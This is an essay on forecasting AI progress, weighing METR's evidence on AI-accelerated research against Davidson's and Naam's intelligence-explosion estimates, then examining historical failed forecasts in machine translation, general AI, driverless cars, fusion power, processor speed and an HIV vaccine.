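In the last stage, research effort produces better models. Davidson raised his estimate for this stage slightly because some of the recent progress seems to have come from research becoming easier. He adds that people who doubt that AI provided the extra labour should raise theirs by more, since something must have sped up progress. This would apply to anyone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation.

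Davidson sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he expected, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, though he writes that the latter "could still go either way".

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version of this claim, suppose every gain in capability leads, through AI's research, to a further gain *r* times as large. That gain leads to another, and the total is

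total gain = initial gain ÷ (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger to reach 1, *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2. A gain of ten points from new chips or human ideas then grows to between 11.1 and 12.5 points in all, and stops there. If *r* were 1, each gain would produce another just as large, and the process would not die out.

METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is responsible for 0.8 of a total of 2, which makes *r* about 0.4, two to four times Naam's figure but well short of 1. The comparison is crude because it assumes that *r* stays the same, when it could rise as AI takes over more kinds of research or fall as discoveries become harder. The comparison also depends on METR's estimate of AI's share, which METR calls a guess.

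Naam published his essay on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR's report. He wrote in a heading that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR's evidence has weakened that claim, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the loop may also turn out too low, and he acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI. But a company can work twice as fast without its progress becoming self-sustaining. METR's report makes it more likely that AI is adding to research effort, but doesn't show whether AI will add enough to keep up as the problems get harder.

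### Effort relative to difficulty

Premise 2 therefore depends on how researchers' effort grows relative to the difficulty of the problems, not just on their talent and budgets. How much growth is enough depends on the forecast. If the forecast is only that progress will continue, researchers need just enough effort to keep solving some problems, however slowly. If it is that progress will keep its present pace, effort must grow at least as fast as the problems get harder. If it is that AI will reach a milestone by a deadline, the total effort spent by then must be enough for everything the milestone requires.

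Suppose researchers overcame the last obstacle with a year's work at today's level of effort, and the next one needs 100 times as much work. If effort stays constant, that will take 100 years. If effort grows by 7% a year, as research effort did for Moore's law, the work will take about 30 years. If effort triples every year, it will take a little over four years, even if the researchers are no more talented than in the other two cases.

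Misjudging an obstacle also matters less when research effort grows fast. If the next obstacle needs 10,000 times as much work instead of 100 times, researchers whose effort triples every year will overcome it after about eight and a half years, about four years later than if it had needed 100 times as much. With 7% growth, the same misjudgement adds about 66 years. If effort grows fast enough, forecasters may not need to know the difficulty of a poorly understood problem even to within a factor of 100.

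But after eight and a half years of annual tripling, research effort would be about 11,000 times what it is today. No company could hire that many people, and there may not be enough chips, power and money for AI to make up the difference. The calculation also assumes that doubling the effort doubles the work done, which won't be true if the extra researchers, human or AI, have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

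## Failed predictions about machine translation, general AI and driverless cars

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that machine translation research grew from about three full-time researchers and $10,000 in 1952 to 200–250 researchers and $3 million in 1958. The field still missed its most famous deadline by about half a century. Forecasts about general AI and driverless cars also failed, although the forecasters could point to real successes.

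### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that in "five, perhaps three" years machines might well be translating several languages in important fields. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd promised a computer designed specially for translation on the same schedule, according to a press report reproduced in Hutchins (1994).

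*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a translation program with only six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, counting word stems and endings separately. One rule swapped two words, so that the Russian "general major" came out as "major general". Another chose between two translations by looking at the next entry, so the ending after the stem *ugl-* determined whether it was translated as "coal" or "angle". The researchers chose the sentences, just over 60, in advance. Most were about organic chemistry, and none was a question or contained a negative. Reporters were most impressed by the sentences on other subjects, for which the researchers had written special dictionary entries and codes.

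One newspaper also reported a forecast that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins isn't sure that Dostert said it. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only 17 times as many rules, so the forecast depended on new words bringing few new kinds of problem. When the Georgetown group got money for a full-scale project in 1956, it studied the demonstration's coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

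In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used a simple example to explain what machine translation was missing. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" could mean only a writing pen or a playpen. People choose the playpen at once because they know how big these things are. Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. Nearby words can mislead a program. If it chooses the writing pen whenever it finds "inkstand", it gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

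When colleagues asked why nobody could give a machine the necessary knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia. He called this "utterly chimerical" because people can infer endless facts they have never memorised. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five.

Bar-Hillel also explained why the field seemed closer to its goal than it was. If many words in a 20-word Russian sentence have several translations, the sentence may have tens of thousands of possible English versions. Suppose a program settles the translation of 16 words and leaves three choices for each of the other four. Only 81 (3⁴) versions remain, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of them, but the four unsettled words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel compared this to an error that other researchers had named the "80% fallacy".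 He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain impossible.

By 1960, at least one specialist could state the cause of the obstacle precisely, but nobody had a remedy that worked even at small scale or knew how much work finding one would take.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the funding agencies had set up, reported that no one had translated general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then stopped funding translation projects, according to a textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) Open Philanthropy study of early AI forecasts. ALPAC was right about the state of the field, but one of its main arguments was poor. It compared Georgetown's later translations, which needed heavy editing, with those of 1954, which had needed none.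 Hutchins objects that this comparison was meaningless because the researchers had built the 1954 program around a small set of sentences.

The methods that eventually worked relied on large collections of text instead of handwritten rules. From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM used millions of sentences from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely each English word was as a translation of a French one. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began to replace it with neural networks ten years later. Large language models then acquired much of the everyday knowledge that Bar-Hillel had thought out of reach by learning to predict text on a wide range of subjects, and they can correctly translate his example of the toy box and the playpen. Machines had met Dostert's more modest goal by the 2010s, though in 2026 people still check important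 legal and literary translations, and quality is lower in languages with little text.

Dostert didn't foresee this route. Bar-Hillel knew about parts of it but expected little from them. In 1960 he warned translation researchers against overrating statistics, and he doubted that any machine could translate consistently well unless it could learn. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he called speculation about learning machines "premature", which was fair given the computers of the time. *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch, 1996) still mostly agreed with him. But Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He had shown that translation requires knowledge of the world, but not that machines could never acquire it.

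### General AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traced the prediction to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980, though writers often date it to 1965. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI in today's sense. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as handling objects in rough surroundings and dealing with customers face to face.

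Simon's 1957 forecasts are easier to check. In a lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his evidence. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, and another could find proofs in logic. Computers were also composing music, playing a fair game of checkers and designing small electric motors. Simon admitted that there were still "very few" successful programs of the kind he had in mind.

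Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, 30 years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. If that counts as an important theorem, the theorem forecast came true 29 years late. Most psychologists never wrote their theories as programs. The forecast about music is too vague to score.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined the results behind the chess forecast. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. The next year an IBM program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In 1958 Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw described their own program, which they hadn't finished debugging, and wrote that their goals needed only a "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In 1960 their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

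Beating a beginner at chess was a poor guide to the work that remained, because the number of possible lines of play grows so quickly with each move a program looks ahead. If a player typically has about 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, lines. Looking eight moves ahead means considering about 656 billion. Programmers knew this, so they understood the obstacle fairly well. They could see that faster computers would help, but they underestimated how much faster the computers would have to be.

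Researchers understood much less about what general intelligence would require. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, most of them at first expected to find out how people think within a few years. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. *Life* magazine attributed an even bolder forecast of three to eight years to Minsky in 1970, but this is unreliable because he denied making it.

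Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes common sense as the main obstacle. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs made of rules that specialists wrote. These often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they didn't know they had, so they left it out of the rules. Researchers had expected the tasks hardest for people to be hardest for machines, but proving theorems turned out to be easier to program than recognising objects or holding a conversation.

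Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was among the better forecasters. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Two years later he wrote that imitating networks of nerve cells had a long-range future but would probably produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two. The neural networks behind today's AI fit his description quite well, except that they run on ordinary digital chips. Simon's ten-year forecasts relied on a different approach to AI, which used rules of thumb to guide a search for solutions.

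In 2026 AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it writes a lot of software. But machines still can't do every kind of work that people can, 46 years after Simon's deadline. Simon also guessed that people would keep an advantage in rough surroundings, and that guess has been much more accurate than his date.

### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and Dreyfus popularized it. People commit it when they assume that an early success has covered a measurable part of the distance to the final goal. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer to the moon, but it can't climb past the top of the tree.

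Every successful project also had a first step, however, so critics need to show why a particular first step is weak evidence. An early success is good evidence that the goal is near only if it would have been much less likely had the goal been far away. Suppose someone in 1953 gave machine translation a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A program built to translate a few chosen sentences would probably work in either case, with perhaps a 95% chance if the goal was near and a 90% chance if it was far. Seeing it work should raise the estimate only from 20% to 21%. If a program instead translated 100 pages chosen by a stranger, and the chance of this was 60% if the goal was near and 5% if it was far, the estimate should rise from 20% to 75%.

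Bar-Hillel asked for a test of this kind when a group at Georgetown claimed that its program could produce high-quality translations of chemistry texts. He wanted the group either to let outsiders choose the texts or to publish the program. At a demonstration, the group mostly used material it had fully prepared. When it tried a text it had only partly prepared, some of the output was ungrammatical.

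Forecasters can also check whether each further step is getting easier. A. F. R. Brown, another Georgetown researcher, wrote procedures to translate one French sentence, tried them on a second, added whatever was missing and went on to the next. The method probably works for French in general if the thousandth sentence needs almost no new procedures. If it needs as many as the tenth did, the early successes are little help in estimating how much work is left.

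An early success is also better evidence if it contains every essential part of the final achievement. One writer in 1954 compared the translation demonstration to the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. That flight lasted 12 seconds, but it already combined lift, power and control, and within two years the brothers had flown 24 miles. The translation program lacked an essential part, knowledge of the world, and people couldn't add it by improving the parts the program had.

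Critics can also misuse the idea of the fallacy. One of Mitchell's examples is a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3 was much better evidence that progress would continue than the Georgetown demonstration, because it continued a series of similar models that had improved with scale, and it could do many tasks that nobody had programmed it to do. Later models are far more capable. But GPT-3 couldn't show whether the same approach would eventually provide everything general intelligence needs, and critics still argue that continual learning is missing.

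Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, went further and wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. That same year, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of the 1960s was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But weak evidence that AI research will succeed is not evidence that it will fail. In his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert had similarly accused Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine how a program could work as a reason to think none could.

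### Driverless cars

In August 2012 Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 300,000 miles without an accident while the computer was in control. A month later Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years.

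Some ambitious predictions about self-driving cars did not come true. Mitchell cites a 2015 headline in *The Guardian*, which predicted that readers would become permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and a 2016 forecast in *Business Insider* of 10 million self-driving cars by the same year. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Several carmakers had also set 2020 as their target.

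The main obstacle was rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a truck. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car encounters each kind once every million miles on average. The car then encounters a rare situation about every 1,000 miles. If engineers get it to handle 900 kinds, it still encounters one it can't handle about every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for a typical American driver.

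Google's test miles were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed. Americans suffer slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more than one, a company would need its cars to drive *m* miles without a death, where

*e*^(−*m*/100 million) = 0.05

This gives *m* ≈ 300 million miles, a thousand times as far as Google had driven. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to drive that far. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and from simulation, but only if these are a good guide to the rarest and most serious accidents.

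Engineers knew about this obstacle, which they called the long tail. They could state its cause and measure progress by how often a human had to take over. But they didn't know how many kinds of rare situation remained, or how well a car that had learned to handle some would handle others. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers still didn't fully understand why neural networks fail in situations unlike their training data.

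Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. By the end of 2024 Waymo had added only San Francisco and Los Angeles, but by September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*; Holt 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Bloomberg's estimates for each area, reported in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars and about 1,500 square miles. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Each new area seems to take much less work than the first ones, which is good evidence that the method will extend to more cities.

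*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. This is a large business, but far smaller than optimists predicted. In 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars that could provide a million trips a day. *Business Insider* had forecast about 2,800 times as many self-driving cars for 2020 as Waymo is estimated to have in 2026.

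By 2022 many observers had become pessimistic. In October *Bloomberg Businessweek* ran a headline that self-driving cars were "going nowhere", even after $100 billion of investment. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that month, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

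The prediction in the *Businessweek* headline proved wrong within about two years. Farley may still be right about profits, especially as Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. But "a long way off" gives no date, so it deserves no more credit than an optimist's "eventually". People who concluded in 2023 that driverless taxis in general were finished were wrong, though that conclusion was right for Cruise.

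In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. He kept this prediction in his annual reviews in 2022 and 2023. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, so Brooks's forecast was more than seven years too late by the standard that counts Brin's as three years too early. Nobody drives Waymo's cars remotely in normal operation, though Brooks could object that remote staff sometimes advise them.

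### Why the successes came late

In all three cases, researchers handled the common situations early, and the remaining ones required much broader abilities. Critics often identified the difficulty correctly, but neither they nor the optimists could say how much work overcoming it would take.

The forecasters were also wrong about how progress would happen. Dostert expected to add rules, and Simon expected to improve programs that searched for solutions. Both translation and general AI advanced mainly through learning from huge amounts of data, which Bar-Hillel and Shannon had mentioned as a distant possibility. Popular forecasts about driverless cars were for private cars that could go anywhere, but Waymo succeeded first with taxis in areas it had mapped in detail. Someone could therefore be right that the favoured approach would fail and still be wrong that nothing would work. This is a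 reason to expect researchers to get around today's obstacles eventually, but it does little to help predict when.

Missed deadlines can also cause further delay by driving investors away. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that disappointed expectations could lead to an "AI Winter", in which funding for the whole field would collapse, and one had begun by the end of the decade. Ford and General Motors gave up on driverless taxis while engineers were still making progress on the technical problems. Waymo survived the same years because Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept funding it.

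## Failed predictions about fusion power, processor speed and an HIV vaccine

Three well-known cases outside AI in which able people forecast a success that didn't come when they expected are fusion power, Intel's forecasts of processor speed and the US government's forecast of an HIV vaccine. The forecasters differed most in how well they understood the obstacles. Fusion researchers hardly understood theirs in the 1950s, while chip designers had known about theirs for almost 30 years. Fusion researchers also blame missed deadlines on a lack of money.

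### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release this energy "in a controlled manner within the next two decades", as Gateway House quotes him. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists thought the forecast highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. When reporters asked him again at the next conference, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

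Bhabha had some grounds for hope. Hydrogen bombs already released fusion energy, and no known law of physics ruled out releasing it gradually. Nuclear fission had gone from the first chain reaction in 1942 to a small Soviet power station in 1954. But fission is easier to start, because neutrons carry no electric charge and can enter a nucleus at room temperature. The nuclei in fusion fuel repel one another, so engineers have to heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which no solid container can hold.

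Most researchers tried to hold the plasma with magnetic fields. To get back as much energy as they put in, they needed a high enough value of *n* × *τ*, where *n* is the plasma's density and *τ* is how long it keeps its heat. With the easiest fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), a plasma less than a hundred-thousandth as dense as air has to keep its heat for roughly a second. Researchers could therefore measure their progress towards a known target.

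Early fusion researchers didn't know how plasma escapes. In the simplest machines, an electric current runs through the plasma and creates a magnetic field that squeezes it into a column. If the column bends slightly, the field becomes stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the bend further out. If the column narrows at one point, the field there gets stronger and narrows it more. Extra magnets can suppress both instabilities, but finer turbulence still carries heat away. Early theory implied that doubling the magnetic field would cut the losses to a quarter, but in many experiments of the 1960s they seemed to fall only by half.

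In January 1958 the British laboratory at Harwell announced that a machine of this type, called ZETA, was giving off neutrons, as fusing deuterium does. The laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was "90 percent certain" the neutrons came from fusion. ITER's *Sixty years ago* quotes one of the next day's headlines, "A Sun of our own!" Cockcroft's colleague Peter Thonemann wouldn't commit himself, and TIME's *Toward H-Power* warned that powerful electrical discharges can produce "false neutrons" in other ways. Instabilities had in fact produced ZETA's neutrons by creating electric fields that shot some nuclei into others at high speed, while most of the plasma was too cool for useful fusion. Harwell had to temper its claims months later, according to the American Institute of Physics. ZETA would probably have produced neutrons whether or not fusion power was near, so they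 were weak evidence for Bhabha's date.

In 1968 Soviet researchers reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine with a strong magnetic field around the ring. By 1976 American officials were confident enough to draw up schedules. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five levels of effort. With the maximum effort, a demonstration power plant might run in about 1990. An "aggressive" programme aimed for 1998 and a moderate one for the early twenty-first century. At the lowest level, researchers might never build a practical plant.

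People who defend the fusion forecasts often cite this plan, because it never got the funding it required. In 1978 dollars, the aggressive programme needed $410 million in 1978 and $879 million in 1988. Congress provided a little over $300 million in 1988, worth less than $200 million in 1978 dollars. The 1998 date depended on funding the programme didn't get, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction.

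But more money might not have been enough. ERDA listed physics results as a separate influence on the schedule. Under the aggressive programme, the planners expected a tokamak plant in 1995 if the research went well and in 2005 if it went less well. If a review in 1979 found poor results, they would reconsider the approach, and they gave no date for that case. They also put the total cost at between $14.8 billion and $16.2 billion for the three middle levels of effort. They assumed that they knew roughly how much work remained and that funding mainly determined how fast people would do it.

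The clearest evidence against that assumption is the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which did get its funding. It started in December 1982, about a year and a half later than planned. Its builders hoped to get as much power from fusion as they used to heat the plasma, but at its best, in 1994, they got about a quarter. About two thirds of the world's fusion researchers worked outside the United States in 1976, and no other country built a fusion power plant either. More money would probably have brought results sooner, but there is no good way to tell whether by five years or thirty.

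On 5 December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California obtained 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel capsule after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In 2025 they reached 8.6 megajoules. They didn't use magnetic confinement, and the US government had paid for the facility mainly to support its nuclear weapons. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot produced less than 3% of the energy it used.

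As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to customers. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, isn't due to run on deuterium and tritium until 2039, though several private companies hope to produce power sooner. Bhabha's forecast was met 47 years late if the 2022 result counts as the method he had in mind, but it is 51 years overdue if he meant useful electricity, as TIME reported.

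### Processor speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it can take each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. In December 2000, when Intel's fastest processor ran at 1.5 GHz, the company presented a new transistor that it expected to use in 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (Bekker, 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). Two months later, in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Intel executive Gelsinger (2001) forecast 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. That June, Intel (2001) announced that it had found "no fundamental barriers" to another decade of progress and expected processors of nearly 20 GHz in about 2007.

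These forecasts relied heavily on past success. In 1989 Gelsinger and others at Intel had predicted that processors would run at more than 250 MHz in 2000, a sixth of the speed they reached. Clock speeds had grown 50-fold in a decade. If they had then doubled every two years from 1.5 GHz, they would have reached about 48 GHz by the end of 2010, so even 30 GHz may have looked cautious. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at &lt; 1 volt* likewise argued that because Intel had raised the speed of its previous design almost ninefold, it could do something similar with the new one.

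The speed came largely from shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, explained why this worked so well. Suppose engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions, and the voltage it runs on, by the same factor *κ*. It then switches *κ* times as fast. The power it uses when switching is roughly

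*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of times it switches per second. Shrinking divides *C* and *V* by *κ* and allows engineers to multiply *f* by *κ*, so the new power is

(*C*/*κ*) × (*V*/*κ*)² × *κf* = *P*/*κ*²

The transistor's area also shrinks by a factor of *κ*², so the power used per square millimetre stays the same. This is called Dennard scaling. If *κ* is 1.4, which was typical of a new generation of chips, engineers can fit twice as many transistors into the same space and run them 40% faster without making the chip hotter. Dennard and colleagues made transistors a fifth of the usual size and found that they behaved much as the rules predicted.

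They reported one exception in the same paper. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. The leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and making the transistor smaller doesn't change that relationship. In a typical transistor, each 0.1-volt reduction multiplies the leakage by about ten, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 volts multiplies it by about 1,000. In 1974 the leakage was so small that this hardly mattered for most processors.

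By the early 2000s it mattered a great deal. Engineers couldn't lower the threshold much further, and a transistor switches slowly unless its operating voltage is well above the threshold. They therefore had to keep the operating voltage at around one volt. When *V* stays the same, the calculation becomes

(*C*/*κ*) × *V*² × *κf* = *P*

Each transistor now uses as much power as its predecessor in half the space, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) adds that designers had already used up much of the room for extra heat. They had been doubling clock speed with each generation, a faster increase than smaller transistors alone allowed, and power density had risen 30-fold.

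Current also leaked through the insulation that separates a transistor's gate, its control terminal, from the silicon below. By 2004, some critical parts of a transistor were only five or six layers of atoms thick, according to the New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). Intel acknowledged in May 2004 that it had hit a "thermal wall". In October it cancelled its 4 GHz processor and stopped at 3.8 GHz. This ended a 25-year run in which speeds had risen more than 750-fold, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*.

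Few obstacles could have been easier to foresee. In *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the forum commenter sebnickel cites a 1995 paper, co-written by Dennard, which concluded that both kinds of leakage would remain fairly harmless until 2004. Gelsinger warned in 2001 that processors would use far too much power if trends continued, yet he ended the same paper with his forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. That November, 27 years after Dennard's 1974 paper, Intel (2001) said the industry had "only recently begun to identify" power, heat and leakage as problems.

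The experts knew the cause and roughly when it would matter, but they didn't know whether someone would find a remedy in time. The industry's official 2005 roadmap still had clock speeds growing by about 17% a year until 2022. In 2007 its editors cut this to 8%. The roadmap described its figures as ambitious targets, and sebnickel asked several insiders whether that was true or the earlier editions had missed the problem. Dennard, who had described the limit, replied that he couldn't say, but that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He took the industry's record as a reason to hesitate before predicting failure.

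Engineers solved one of the two problems. After about ten years of work, they replaced the insulation with a thicker layer of a hafnium-based material, a change Intel (2007) called one of the biggest advances in transistor design. But current still leaked through transistors that were switched off, so clock speeds didn't return to their old rate of growth. In 2026 the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

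Computing continued to improve by other means, which Gelsinger had listed in 2001. One was to put several processors, or cores, on a chip. He cited a rule of thumb that doubling the area of a single processor makes it only about 1.4 times as fast, whereas two processors can do almost twice as much of some kinds of work. Running the cores a little slower also saves a lot of power. At 80% of the original speed and voltage, two cores use 2 × 0.8 × 0.8², or about 1.02, times the power of the original single core and can do 1.6 times the work. Another was to build circuits for particular tasks.

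Gelsinger also predicted that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and perform a trillion operations a second. Intel's six-core desktop processor of 2010 had 1.17 billion transistors, but it ran at only 3.3 GHz and fell well short of a trillion operations a second. Graphics chips had already passed a trillion in 2008, at clock speeds below 1 GHz, because they did hundreds of calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do nearly 1,000 trillion simple operations a second at less than 2 GHz. A prediction in 2000 that computers would keep getting much more powerful would have been right, even though the prediction of 10 GHz processors was wrong.

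The extra cores don't help with every task. If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel and the rest has to run in order, 16 cores make it 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/16), or 6.4, times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Training a neural network involves huge numbers of calculations that can run in parallel, so AI researchers lost much less when clock speeds stopped rising than people whose programs had to run one step at a time.

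### An HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, a virus later named HIV. In her statement, which the health official McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". People have often remembered this as a promise of a finished vaccine. The Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, for example, describes a hope that scientists could produce one within two years. The first American trial began in August 1987, only about 16 months later than Heckler had forecast, but nobody has yet produced a vaccine that works well enough to license.

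Heckler also predicted that a blood test would be widely available within about six months, but it took about 11. Scientists already had a test that worked in the laboratory and had to produce it on a large scale and get it approved. For the vaccine, they had only a new way to grow the virus in quantity. This was useful because manufacturers made many vaccines by growing a virus and then killing or weakening it, but it was not evidence that such a vaccine would protect anyone from HIV. Heckler later said that the two-year estimate came from Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had grown the virus. According to MIT Technology Review, the science journalist Judith Randal had doubts at the time.

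Vaccines usually work by imitating an infection from which many people recover. Survivors of smallpox and measles are immune afterwards, so researchers know that the human body can defeat those viruses and what kind of immune response to aim for. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally. The virus inserts its genes into a person's own cells within days of infection, and some of these cells then lie dormant where the immune system can't find them. An HIV vaccine therefore has to prevent nearly all infection from the start, while many other vaccines only have to keep an infection mild. A vaccine made from weakened live HIV would be too dangerous, because the virus could settle in the body permanently and might regain its strength.

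HIV also mutates extremely fast. Its genome is about 9,700 chemical letters long, so about 29,000 different single-letter changes are possible. The virus makes roughly one copying error for every three cells it infects. If it infects 10 million cells a day, it makes more than 3 million errors, so almost any single-letter change that would help it escape an antibody appears somewhere in the body every day. Sugar molecules also cover much of the virus's surface, leaving antibodies few places to attach. In 1984, researchers had barely begun to discover most of this.

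A vaccine's efficacy is the percentage by which it lowers the infection rate compared with a placebo. In the most successful HIV vaccine trial, in Thailand, 51 people in the vaccine group and 74 in a placebo group of about the same size were infected, so the efficacy was 1 − 51/74, or 31%.

| Trial | Year of main result | Volunteers | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX, mainly North America | 2003 | about 5,400 | 6%, statistically no different from zero |
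| AIDSVAX, Thailand | 2003 | about 2,500 | 0.1% |
| STEP, mainly the Americas | 2007 | about 3,000 | none, with more infections among some vaccinated men |
| RV144, Thailand | 2009 | about 16,400 | 31% |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | 2020 | about 5,400 | none |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2021 | about 2,600 | 14%, statistically no different from zero |
| Mosaico, Europe and the Americas | 2023 | about 3,900 | none |

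The Thai result was only just statistically significant, and the protection seemed to fade after the first year. Researchers couldn't explain this small success, so it gave them little idea of what to do next. They adapted the vaccine to the strain of HIV common in South Africa and tested it in the HVTN 702 trial, where there were slightly more infections in the vaccine group than in the placebo group.

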